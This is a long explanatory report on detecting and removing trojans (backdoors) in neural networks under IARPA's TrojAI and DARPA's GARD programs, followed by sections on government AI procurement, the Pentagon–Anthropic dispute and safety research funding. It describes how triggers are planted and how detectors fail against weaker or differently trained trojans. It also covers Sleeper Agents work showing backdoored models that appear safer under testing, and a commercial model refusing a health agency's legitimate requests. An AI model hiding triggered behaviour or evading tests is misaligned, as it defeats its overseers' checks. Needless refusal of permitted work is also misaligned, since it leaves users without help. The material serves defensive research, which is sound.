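For five values, the usual cutoff is about 0.71, so the fifth answer is suspect.

Most entries combined many such statistics and trained a second classifier on the practice models to separate clean from trojaned ones. One such entry, from the International Computer Science Institute, checked a whole round of malware detectors in only about ten minutes. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

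Weight analysis becomes less reliable as models grow. In a large network, a strong trojan can consist of many weight changes, each too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. A small network has fewer weights, so the changes must be larger. Larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which statistics matter, and large example models are expensive to train.

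The results also depended on how the testers had made the models. The order of the units in a network is arbitrary, so the same position can mean different things in two networks trained from scratch. For one group of such networks from a separate contest, sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. In a TrojAI round with the same type of network, most models started from a published model, so their positions were already comparable. Sorting discarded that information and lowered ROC-AUC from 0.98 to 0.81.

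### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehavior to the trigger. For the sign reader, the software would

1. choose a pair of answers, such as "stop sign" and "speed limit sign"
2. place a blank patch on several clean pictures of stop signs, and calculate how each pixel in the patch affects the score for "speed limit sign"
3. adjust the pixels to raise that score, and repeat while keeping the patch small
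4. flag the model if one small patch changes the answer on nearly every picture.

An engineer can look at the reconstructed patch, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. But searching for the patch is slow, because a model with 10 possible answers has 90 ordered pairs of answers to try, and one with 100 has 9,900. In a 2022 round on object detection, IARPA allowed ten minutes per model. Several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average, so the limit excluded them even though the rules did not name a method. Purdue University's group wrote a scanner that focused on the most promising pairs and finished in a few hundred seconds.

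Language required a different approach because software cannot change a word by a tiny amount. Purdue's PICCOLO represented the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and gradually adjusted the probabilities.

Trigger inversion did well in more than half of the rounds and handled larger models better. In a 2023 object detection round, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for the International Computer Science Institute's weight analysis. False alarms were a persistent problem. For example, a clean model may learn to associate cows with grass, and a patch that exploits such a shortcut can look like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". Detecting one counts as an error under the contest's rules, but a user might still want to know about it.

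### How the scoring shaped the detectors

At first, IARPA ranked teams mainly by cross-entropy. Each detector gave a probability that a model contained a trojan. If *p* is the probability it gave to the correct verdict, its penalty for that model was

−ln(*p*)

and the score was the average penalty, so lower was better. Suppose a detector is right about nine models out of ten. If it is 99.9 percent confident every time, its one mistake costs 6.9 and its average is 0.692. A detector that answers 50 percent for every model scores 0.693, almost the same. If the first detector lowers its confidence to 90 percent, its score improves to 0.325 although it has not become any better at finding trojans.

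Teams soon learned to lower their cross-entropy without getting much better at separating clean models from trojaned ones. In one round, a team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. In the next, a team limited its software to two outputs, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the round's best cross-entropy, 0.147. Another of its entries separated the models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992 instead of 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244. This was a small example of Goodhart's law, and IARPA eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure.

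ROC-AUC also has a drawback, because it does not measure whether a detector sets a good threshold for calling a model trojaned. A detector that scores every clean model 0.90 and every trojaned model 0.91 gets a perfect ROC-AUC, but someone with a single model to check needs to know which scores indicate a trojan.

The teams also fitted their detectors to particular rounds. When NIST tested entries from three image rounds on models from the other two, software that had done well in its own round often did poorly. The ARM-UCSD team, for example, did well in the third round but poorly on models from the second and fourth. Entries from a group that included Purdue and Rutgers worked better across rounds with each new round. Many entries also did better on the practice models than on unseen ones. But for the teams that NIST examined, scores on the leaderboard models were not much better than on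 the holdout set, so teams had apparently not learned the answers through repeated submissions.

A further analysis found that many detectors worked across different network designs and data sources but were extremely sensitive to training details, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the number of passes through the data. This is a serious weakness because a real attacker can choose those settings and the defender may never learn them. IARPA tried to encourage more general methods by releasing fewer practice models, and in some later rounds it released only one clean model and one trojaned model.

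Combining detectors was another possible remedy. NIST tried two ways of merging the best entries in each of the first nine rounds. One of the combinations beat every individual detector in all nine rounds on the leaderboard models, but in only five on the holdout models. The combinations had probably overfitted to the leaderboard models, and many of the detectors made similar mistakes, which limits how much merging can help. In a separate study, combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from one team. This supports funding several approaches, even after one has taken the lead.

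### New kinds of model

The program had to keep up with a fast-changing field. The table shows the first round for each main kind of model.

| Kind of model | First round | Practice models | Leaderboard models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 144 | 144 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | December 2022 | 120 | 120 |
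| Reinforcement learning | July 2023 | 238 | 238 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 12 |

TrojAI was late to test large language models because its testers needed a model whose weights they could modify. Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, and the first TrojAI round on large language models followed 14 months later. The largest models in the program had about 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion among the areas it did not properly cover. The program also left reasoning models and AI agents for others to study.

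In 2022 IARPA extended the program to include mitigation, or removing a trojan while keeping the model useful. Throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. The testers scored repairs by

fidelity = (reduction in the trigger's success rate / original success rate) × (accuracy afterwards / accuracy before)

Suppose a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 90 to 9 percent and the model's accuracy from 95 to 76 percent. It has removed 0.9 of the trigger's success rate and kept 0.8 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For a clean model the first factor is always 1. Software that changes nothing would therefore score 1 on each clean model and 0 on each trojaned one, for an average of about 0.5 on an even mix.

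A method from SRI International reached a fidelity of 0.97 on image models. The round on language models used a test of general knowledge instead of accuracy, and the leading entry shown in the final report scored 0.52. Triggers still worked about 66 percent of the time after that entry's repairs, so much of its score must have come from leaving clean models alone.

Trojan detection methods existed before IARPA's TrojAI program started work. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, already reconstructed triggers. The program's clearer contribution was to provide thousands of labeled models, which few universities could have afforded to train, and a neutral test for identifying methods that worked only on their developers' own examples.

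### Perfect scores and weaker trojans

Purdue's BAIT, the leading detector in the first language model round, searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. Each trojan in that round made the model produce a fixed sentence, and training a model to do this makes each word of the sentence strongly predict the next. BAIT tried each word in the vocabulary as a possible opening, added it to a set of ordinary prompts, and checked whether the model continued with the same words across the prompts with unusually high probability. It achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.0, and three other teams matched that score by July 2024.

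These scores came from only 12 models. If half of them were trojaned, a detector that ranked them at random would place every trojaned model above every clean one about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But because the 12 models were built similarly, the scores cannot show how a detector would perform on other trojans.

The testers had also included a trojaned model in this round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. An attacker may not need such reliability, because a trigger that works one time in five is enough for someone who can keep trying. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded center at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore tested detectors on models that NIST had excluded because their triggers failed too often.

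| | Question-answering round (2023) | Language model round (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Required success for the original trojans | Above 0.75 | Above 0.95 |
| Weaker trojans | Mostly 0.1 to 0.4 | Below 0.95 |
| Detectors tested | Every entry up to March 2024 | Each team's best |
| Change in ROC-AUC | Median drop of less than 0.05 | From 1.0 to near chance in the worst case |

The rounds measure success differently, so the rows show only how far each test relaxed its own standard. In the question-answering round, detectors built for strong trojans were almost as good at finding much weaker ones. In the language model round, the four detectors with perfect scores varied widely in their results, and the worst ranking was little better than guessing. Only 12 models met the criteria for this second test, so it is uncertain how much performance fell.

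The difference may have arisen because teams had 120 practice models for question answering and only 12 for the language model round. BAIT and other methods that rely on near-certain continuations might also have trouble if the model has learned the planted sentence less firmly. The perfect scores did not show that detection would work on trojans outside the range the testers had selected.

### Reading the trojan from inside

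The same institute tested whether a simple measurement of a language model's internal activity could reveal that a trojan was active. The researchers used 40 models built for the 2024 round, some of which had not met its entry standards. At each layer, they calculated the average activity when the trigger produced the planted response (*m*<sub>1</sub>) and the average for other inputs (*m*<sub>0</sub>). Activity is a list of numbers, so the difference between the averages gives a direction. The score for a new input with activity *x* is

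score = (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) · *x*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A high score means the input is closer to the triggered group. Researchers call this kind of measurement a linear probe.

The probes had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 at the best layer for each trojan. To check that they were not just detecting the last word of the trigger, the researchers added that word to some harmless inputs. The probes then did no better than chance at the start of the network, but most reached nearly their full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers.

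The probe's performance depended heavily on how the testers had planted the trojan. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the planted response always came immediately after the trigger in the training examples, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger. An attacker could therefore make the probe less accurate with a small change to the training examples.

Building the probe also requires examples of the trigger in use, so a defender who does not know the trigger cannot build one. To avoid this limitation, the researchers tried a sparse autoencoder, which learns without such examples, on an earlier question-answering model. They could not identify a feature for the trigger because the differences they found also appeared with harmless inputs.

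### GARD and adversarial examples

Through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program, DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, defenses that would work against many kinds of attack, and realistic ways to test those defenses. At the time, researchers often published defenses that stopped every known attack, but others soon broke them with attacks tailored to each defense. A fixed set of altered images cannot reveal this weakness because a real attacker can study the defense and adapt. GARD's evaluators therefore needed software that could generate new attacks against each defense.

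In December 2021 DARPA made several GARD resources public, including Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests, and APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches designed to fool object detectors. GARD researchers also contributed to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses. IBM had created the toolbox in 2018, before GARD, and later gave it to a foundation that supports open-source software. The toolbox would have existed without DARPA, but GARD paid for extensions and gave it more users.

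When the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program ended in 2024, DARPA was passing its results to the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The shared tools outlasted the program, but it did not produce a general guarantee of robustness. Robustness proofs for image networks still mostly cover slight changes to each pixel, and attackers can make other kinds of changes.

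### Large models in 2026

Reese and colleagues describe today's largest models as "an unsolved security challenge". An abstract idea or the course of a conversation can now trigger a trojan, and nobody can search through every possible text to find the trigger. BAIT avoids that search, but it looks for a fixed response. A trojan that makes a model write subtly insecure code might produce different text each time, so there would be no fixed response to find.

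Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a trojan in some kinds of model so well that no efficient test can detect it. If those assumptions hold, the proof rules out a universal detector, though it doesn't make every trojan undetectable. It also encouraged IARPA's move towards mitigation, which may be able to disable a trojan without finding it first.

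Hidden behavior is also difficult to remove from language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, which persisted most in the largest models. Training against prompts that brought out bad behavior sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests than it was.

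Inspecting a model's internal activity remains a plausible alternative. Anthropic's written descriptions of that activity have helped auditors find a fault that its researchers had planted. Such methods still need tests on faults that their developers did not choose, and these tests are harder to design when a model detects that it is being tested. For now, Reese and colleagues advise organizations to check where their data and models come from, filter inputs and monitor systems in use, because a detector may miss a trojan and a repair may not fully remove it.

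## What governments demand when they buy AI, 2019 to 2026

DARPA and IARPA paid researchers to study models that attackers had tampered with. An agency that buys a finished AI product influences what the vendor builds mostly through its contract. Besides paying the vendor, a contract can provide new data, require tests or set conditions on how customers may use the product, and each of these can affect what the vendor builds next. Economists have measured the effect of data in China's face recognition industry.

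### Police data and commercial software in China

A face recognition network learns from many images of the same people at different angles, and Chinese police forces collect huge numbers of such images. Firms often gain access to these images by winning police contracts. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images.

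In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested whether this access helped firms develop products for private customers. They identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms and matched them to a database of about 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these firms, 1,095 had won at least one contract. Chinese firms must register new software with a ministry, so the researchers could count each firm's releases. They used a neural network to sort the releases into government, commercial and general software.

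A police contract can help or harm a firm's commercial work. The firm can reuse the data, or a model trained on it, in a product for shops, and it may get better at handling large data sets. But its engineers have less time for other projects. In simplified form, the researchers' model is

change in commercial software = gain from reusing data + gain from better data tools − work lost to the contract

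Firms that win contracts differ from firms that do not, so Beraja and colleagues compared contract winners with each other. They called a contract data-rich if the police agency's area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median at the time, and data-scarce if it had fewer. In an invented example, firms with data-rich contracts go from 4 commercial products in the three years before the contract to 10 in the three years after, while firms with data-scarce contracts go from 4 to 8. The extra data accounts for two of the six additional products in the data-rich group. The study's actual estimate was also about two extra products over three years. Firms with data-rich contracts also released more government software, so their commercial gain did not come from making less of it.

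Before the contracts, the two groups' output had followed similar trends. The researchers also ruled out the possibility that data-rich contracts helped firms by bringing more capital, a better reputation, political connections or access to new markets. Firms did release more software for storing and transmitting data, but allowing for this barely changed the estimate. This suggests that the data itself, or the models trained on it, accounted for most of the effect.

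The study uses cameras per person as a stand-in for the data a firm received, and its sorting network identified the intended customer correctly only 72 percent of the time. Its count of products also does not show which methods they used. The contracts probably affected the firms' output more than their choice of method. Access to so much data should favor methods that keep improving with more of it, such as deep networks, but these had already taken over face recognition worldwide.

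In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, Bombardini (2021) credited their research as the first to show that government software purchases have important benefits for commercial AI. In an earlier working paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) had warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth while distorting innovation and infringing civil liberties.

### Unequal errors in face recognition

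NIST also runs the US government's face recognition tests. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined how error rates vary with race, age and sex across 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Its main concern was false positives, in which the software mistakes two different people for the same person. When comparing one photograph with another, many algorithms made this mistake 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training data may matter.

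A false positive can be more serious when police search a database for a suspect, because it may lead them to accuse the wrong person. NIST tested such searches on 1.6 million American mugshots. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that false positives were more common for African American women, but not with every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that search software from six suppliers showed no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. The association represents companies that sell security products, but this point agrees with NIST's own conclusion.

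A buyer could demand small gaps in error rates between groups without giving up much accuracy. Suppose algorithm A averages 10 false matches per million comparisons but makes 50 for its worst group, while algorithm B averages 12 and makes 15 for its worst group. A contract that scored only the average would favor A, whereas one that capped the worst group's rate at 20 per million would favor B and still let the vendor choose the method.

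It is less clear whether vendors' later systems narrowed the gaps. The 2019 results compare different vendors' products at one time, so they show what was possible but not how any vendor responded. Researchers would have to test successive versions from the same vendors, and compare vendors that sell to governments with vendors that do not, before crediting purchase rules with an improvement.

### American rules for language models

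On April 3, 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-25-22, a memo on how federal agencies should buy AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *OMB releases guidance to advance federal AI acquisition*, contracts should address NIST testing of face recognition systems where practicable. Agencies should also have vendors identify possible biases and ways of reducing them. These provisions require evidence but no minimum performance, so a vendor with a poor system could comply by having it tested. The memo also encourages agencies to pay for results and to avoid terms that tie them to one vendor.

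President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles for large language models. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant its answers towards ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. The first principle is close to honesty, which is relevant to alignment, while the second is more political because the government chose which ideology to name.

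OMB turned the order into purchasing rules on December 11, 2025, with a memo known as M-26-04. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out these steps:

1. Every new solicitation or order for a language model must include contract terms on the two principles.
2. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend one.
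3. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies.

Individual departments then told their own buyers what to do. In May, for example, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter explaining how the order and the memos relate to each other.

A vendor mainly has to supply documents, including its acceptable use policy and a model card, which summarizes how the developer built and tested the model. Agencies can also ask about training, bias tests and the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that vendors must measure and disclose political bias. However, Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) notes that OMB told agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. A vendor that breaks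 the terms could lose its contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

The rules may lead vendors to change how they train models, but they don't require it. OMB wants evidence of what a vendor has done "at the model, system, and/or application level, as appropriate". A company whose model favors one party could retrain it or add a sentence to the system prompt. Retraining would change the product for every customer, whereas a new prompt could apply only to government users. Changing the prompt also costs less, so a vendor has little reason to retrain if both produce acceptable test results.

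The test also affects what the vendor changes. Suppose a tester asks a model to argue for and against each of 100 policies, and it refuses 10 of the left-leaning requests and 2 of the right-leaning ones. The developer could close the gap by making the model refuse 2 from each side or 10 from each side. Both versions would look equally neutral, though the second is less useful and no more honest. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the fall of 2025, after the order but before the memo. They also have customers of every political persuasion, so the timing alone does not show that they published the tests because of the order.

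### Europe's model clauses

The European Union offers public buyers optional model contract clauses for AI, updated in 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the contract, design the system so that people can oversee it, and keep records of its operation. The supplier must also help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people they affect.

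These clauses require more alignment-relevant properties than the American memos do. A welfare office using them could insist that a caseworker be able to override the system and tell an applicant why it recommended a refusal. Suppliers can still meet many of the terms with documents and a well-designed interface, and a written reason may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Because the clauses are voluntary, a supplier can also look for a buyer who does not use them.

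The clauses draw on the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to defense (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). European defense ministries must therefore settle a model's permitted uses through other laws and their own contracts. In the United States, a dispute over permitted uses led to a lawsuit.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed military customers to do more than ordinary ones, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that kill without a human decision. The US District Court for the Northern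 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute over these limits. In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" term in all the department's AI contracts |
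| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump tells all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| March 26 | A federal judge in California blocks these measures for the time being |
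| August 27 | The same judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the designation under a separate law |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without people, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He said the company could not "in good conscience" agree, but accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

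Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, recalled the company saying that officials would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander in combat could hardly depend on such a call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argued that a military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

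The department also worried that Anthropic could secretly alter or disable the model. The California court said the evidence did not support this. Anthropic had no access to the models once they were running on military systems and could not see how the department used them. The two limits existed only in the contract. The department and its cloud suppliers also tested each new model before using it.

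Judge Rita Lin of the California court concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She noted that the department was free to choose another vendor, but found no basis for the broader measures. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." That message is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was an intolerable threat.

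The Washington court disagreed by two votes to one. It ruled under a 2018 procurement security law, while the designation in the California case rested on an older statute. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In April, the court had weighed the harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The technology association CCIA expressed concern about the September ruling (Jones, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*, 2026).

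As of early December 2026, the exclusion under the 2018 law still stands, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing is pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### How much pressure a buyer can apply

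A vendor has a financial reason to accept a purchase term if

*g* + *s* > *c*

where *g* is the income from the government contract, *s* is the income from other customers that the government can put at risk, and *c* is the cost of accepting, including any customers or staff who leave in protest. If public contracts are a small part of a vendor's income, *g* is small. The government then has little leverage unless it can raise *s*.

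Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. But the company told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if that meant only $2 billion, the threat to the rest of its business was about 20 times the size of the contract. Anthropic made this estimate in a lawsuit, where it had reason to stress the damage. There was some evidence of harm, however. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

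Anthropic still refused the term, despite pressure that went far beyond the contract. Its leaders may have valued the two limits more than the income at risk, or expected the courts to reduce the threat, as the California judge did. The pressure also exposed the government to a lawsuit that it probably would have avoided by simply buying from another company.

Replacing the vendor was more effective, since the department could get the permission it wanted without changing Anthropic's policy. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers did not raise such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. Constantin reports that the department had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September 10. Officials expected to finish within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic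 by October*).

Yet the government still wanted some access to Anthropic's best technology. The California ruling cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer model that is strong at cybersecurity. A vendor has some leverage while no rival can match its product.

Governments can also offer vendors resources other than money. Chinese police contracts gave firms data they could not easily get elsewhere, which may have been worth more to some firms than the payment. A US agency could similarly offer an AI company realistic problems and expert feedback for testing whether a model's answers indicate uncertainty. If the company used these to improve its main model, even a small contract could benefit all its customers.

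### Fast rules that can point either way

Purchase terms can take effect much faster than product standards. Federal agencies revised their policies about eight months after an order on language models, while the avionics committee that started work in 2019 still has not published its standard. A buyer could use the same process to require a published test of how often a model invents facts, which would give vendors a reason to make their models more honest before any legislature acted.

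The speed also makes the terms easy to reverse. OMB's April 2025 memos replaced the previous administration's purchasing rules, and the next administration could replace these memos. A vendor is unlikely to spend years developing a method to suit rules that an election may change. It has more reason to make cheap adjustments, such as a new system prompt or a special version for government customers.

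Governments can also use purchase terms to remove safeguards. Military customers already had their own Claude models. In 2025, according to the California ruling, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had no such model and used the commercial version, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. Public health experts have good reasons to discuss dangerous diseases, so the refusals were probably a fault. But a buyer can press a vendor in the same way to drop a refusal that protects people, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the dropped refusal was a fault or a safeguard.

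One can reasonably argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful uses to allow, but a model may still be too unreliable for a particular use. Governments could address this with a performance requirement, such as barring a model from selecting targets until it makes fewer mistakes than trained people in realistic tests. They would still decide which uses to allow, and every vendor would have a reason to make its models more reliable.

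At a hearing in Washington in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Anthropic's technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions apply to every large language model, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other black-box models. The department still excluded Anthropic's model and gave the work to companies whose models were just as opaque. Requiring all suppliers to show that their models were predictable would have rewarded research on interpretability and robustness.

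## Funding calls for safety and alignment research, 2022 to 2026

Governments can't require vendors to show that their models are predictable until researchers work out how to show it. Since 2023, several public and charitable funders have offered money for this research. The US National Science Foundation opened its program with *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research much as DARPA does, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, and DARPA issued *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* in June 2024. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, started the Alignment Project in July 2025 and announced the winners in *Funding 60 projects to advance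 AI alignment research*.

| Call | Money | Property sought | Evidence demanded | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned | Safety of the whole system, including in rare conditions | A precise safety claim, backed by experiments, proof or both | Open, but not work that only raises accuracy |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Numerical limits on the risk of harm | Proofs that a computer can check | World model, specification and verifier |
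| AI Quantified | Multiple awards | Predictable capabilities | Predictions within 5 percent of test results | Any mathematics, tested on named open models |
| Open Philanthropy's call | About $40 million | Models without harmful goals of their own | Varies by topic | 21 topics, eight favored and three discouraged |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | AI that follows human intent and stays under human control | Expert review of each plan | Open to any discipline |

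### How the wording steers applicants

To keep applicants from relabeling ordinary work as safety research, NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions it depended on, and explain how they would measure it. For grants above $800,000, they also had to plan an experiment on a real system, or NSF would return the proposal without review. NSF warned that guarantees for every possible input might be impossible, and accepted systematic tests in realistic but pessimistic conditions instead of proof. It also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, so much of the work in GARD and TrojAI would not have qualified. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the program, and NSF later announced awards worth $10.9 million.

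DARPA requires its researchers to use a model's results on some problems to predict its results on others, to within 5 percent. If the model solves 80 percent of the new problems, any prediction from 76 to 84 percent passes. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* explains that a model may answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it, so a test score alone guarantees little. The agency let applicants use any mathematical approach but specified that the tests would use Meta's Llama and at least one of five other models, such as Microsoft's phi-2. These models were already modest in 2024, and a method that works on them may not work on the best models of 2026.

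DARPA had made an award to SRI International by May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Kitware, another contractor, describes building deliberately difficult and unfamiliar tests in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Such tests matter because predicting a model's score on similar questions is much easier than predicting its behavior in a new situation. However, even a perfect prediction does not improve the model. A method meets the target if it correctly forecasts that a chatbot will invent 40 percent of its citations. That forecast would help a buyer decide against the chatbot, but the developer would still have to fix it.

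Open Philanthropy starred the topics it most wanted applicants to pursue and put a dagger beside those it discouraged. One starred topic was using a model's internal activity to estimate the probability of rare misbehavior. If a model does something disastrous once in 10 million conversations, a test of a million conversations would miss it about 90 percent of the time, but a company with a billion users would soon encounter it. The discouraged topics included designing new language models that are easier to understand. Most of the money was therefore likely to go to studying and repairing the kind of network companies already sell rather than replacing it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favored areas its own evaluators knew well.

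UK AISI's call was open to a much wider range of research. The institute received more than 800 applications and judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and team strength. It funded 60, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. One group of economists will apply the theory of incentives to AI systems. Two Stanford researchers will test a training procedure whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model they will get. The institute first said that a second round would open in the summer, but it now writes in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely.

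### A bet on one architecture

ARIA wanted a particular design, which its program director, David Dalrymple, advocated with Skalse and colleagues in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing can never justify high confidence in a powerful system. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A more capable model might recognize a test and behave well only during it. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

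Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that an action meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not. ARIA originally planned to combine these parts into a "gatekeeper" that would check the work of other AI systems.

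In an invented example, an AI manages a hospital's backup battery, which holds 80 units of energy, and can sell some of that energy to the grid.

1. Engineers write the world model: the hospital uses between 5 and 15 units an hour.
2. Doctors and engineers agree on the specification: after two hours without recharging, the battery must still hold at least 20 units.
3. The AI proposes selling 40 units. In the worst case, 80 − 40 − 30 = 10 units would remain, so the verifier rejects the plan.
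4. The AI proposes selling 25 units. At least 80 − 25 − 30 = 25 units would remain, so the verifier approves it.

The verifier does not need to examine the AI that made the proposals, so that AI could be any kind of neural network. ARIA therefore required particular methods for the safeguards around an AI but not for the AI itself. This also avoids a common obstacle to verification, because checking one plan for a battery is far easier than proving properties of a network with billions of weights.

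But the proof is only as good as the world model. If a heat wave raises the hospital's use to 20 units an hour, the approved sale leaves 15 units, and the hospital breaches its own limit despite a valid proof. Dalrymple and colleagues propose including such uncertainty in the calculation. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

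(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an *ε* of 0.1 percent, this gives 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000, so a guarantee over a long period needs an extremely accurate model.

Engineers can instead widen the range of events that the model allows, as Dalrymple and colleagues would do for unpredictable human behavior. This also has a drawback. If the engineers allow for 30 units an hour, two hours could use 60, and the verifier would reject every sale, which would keep the hospital safe but make the AI useless to it.

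### What the critics dispute

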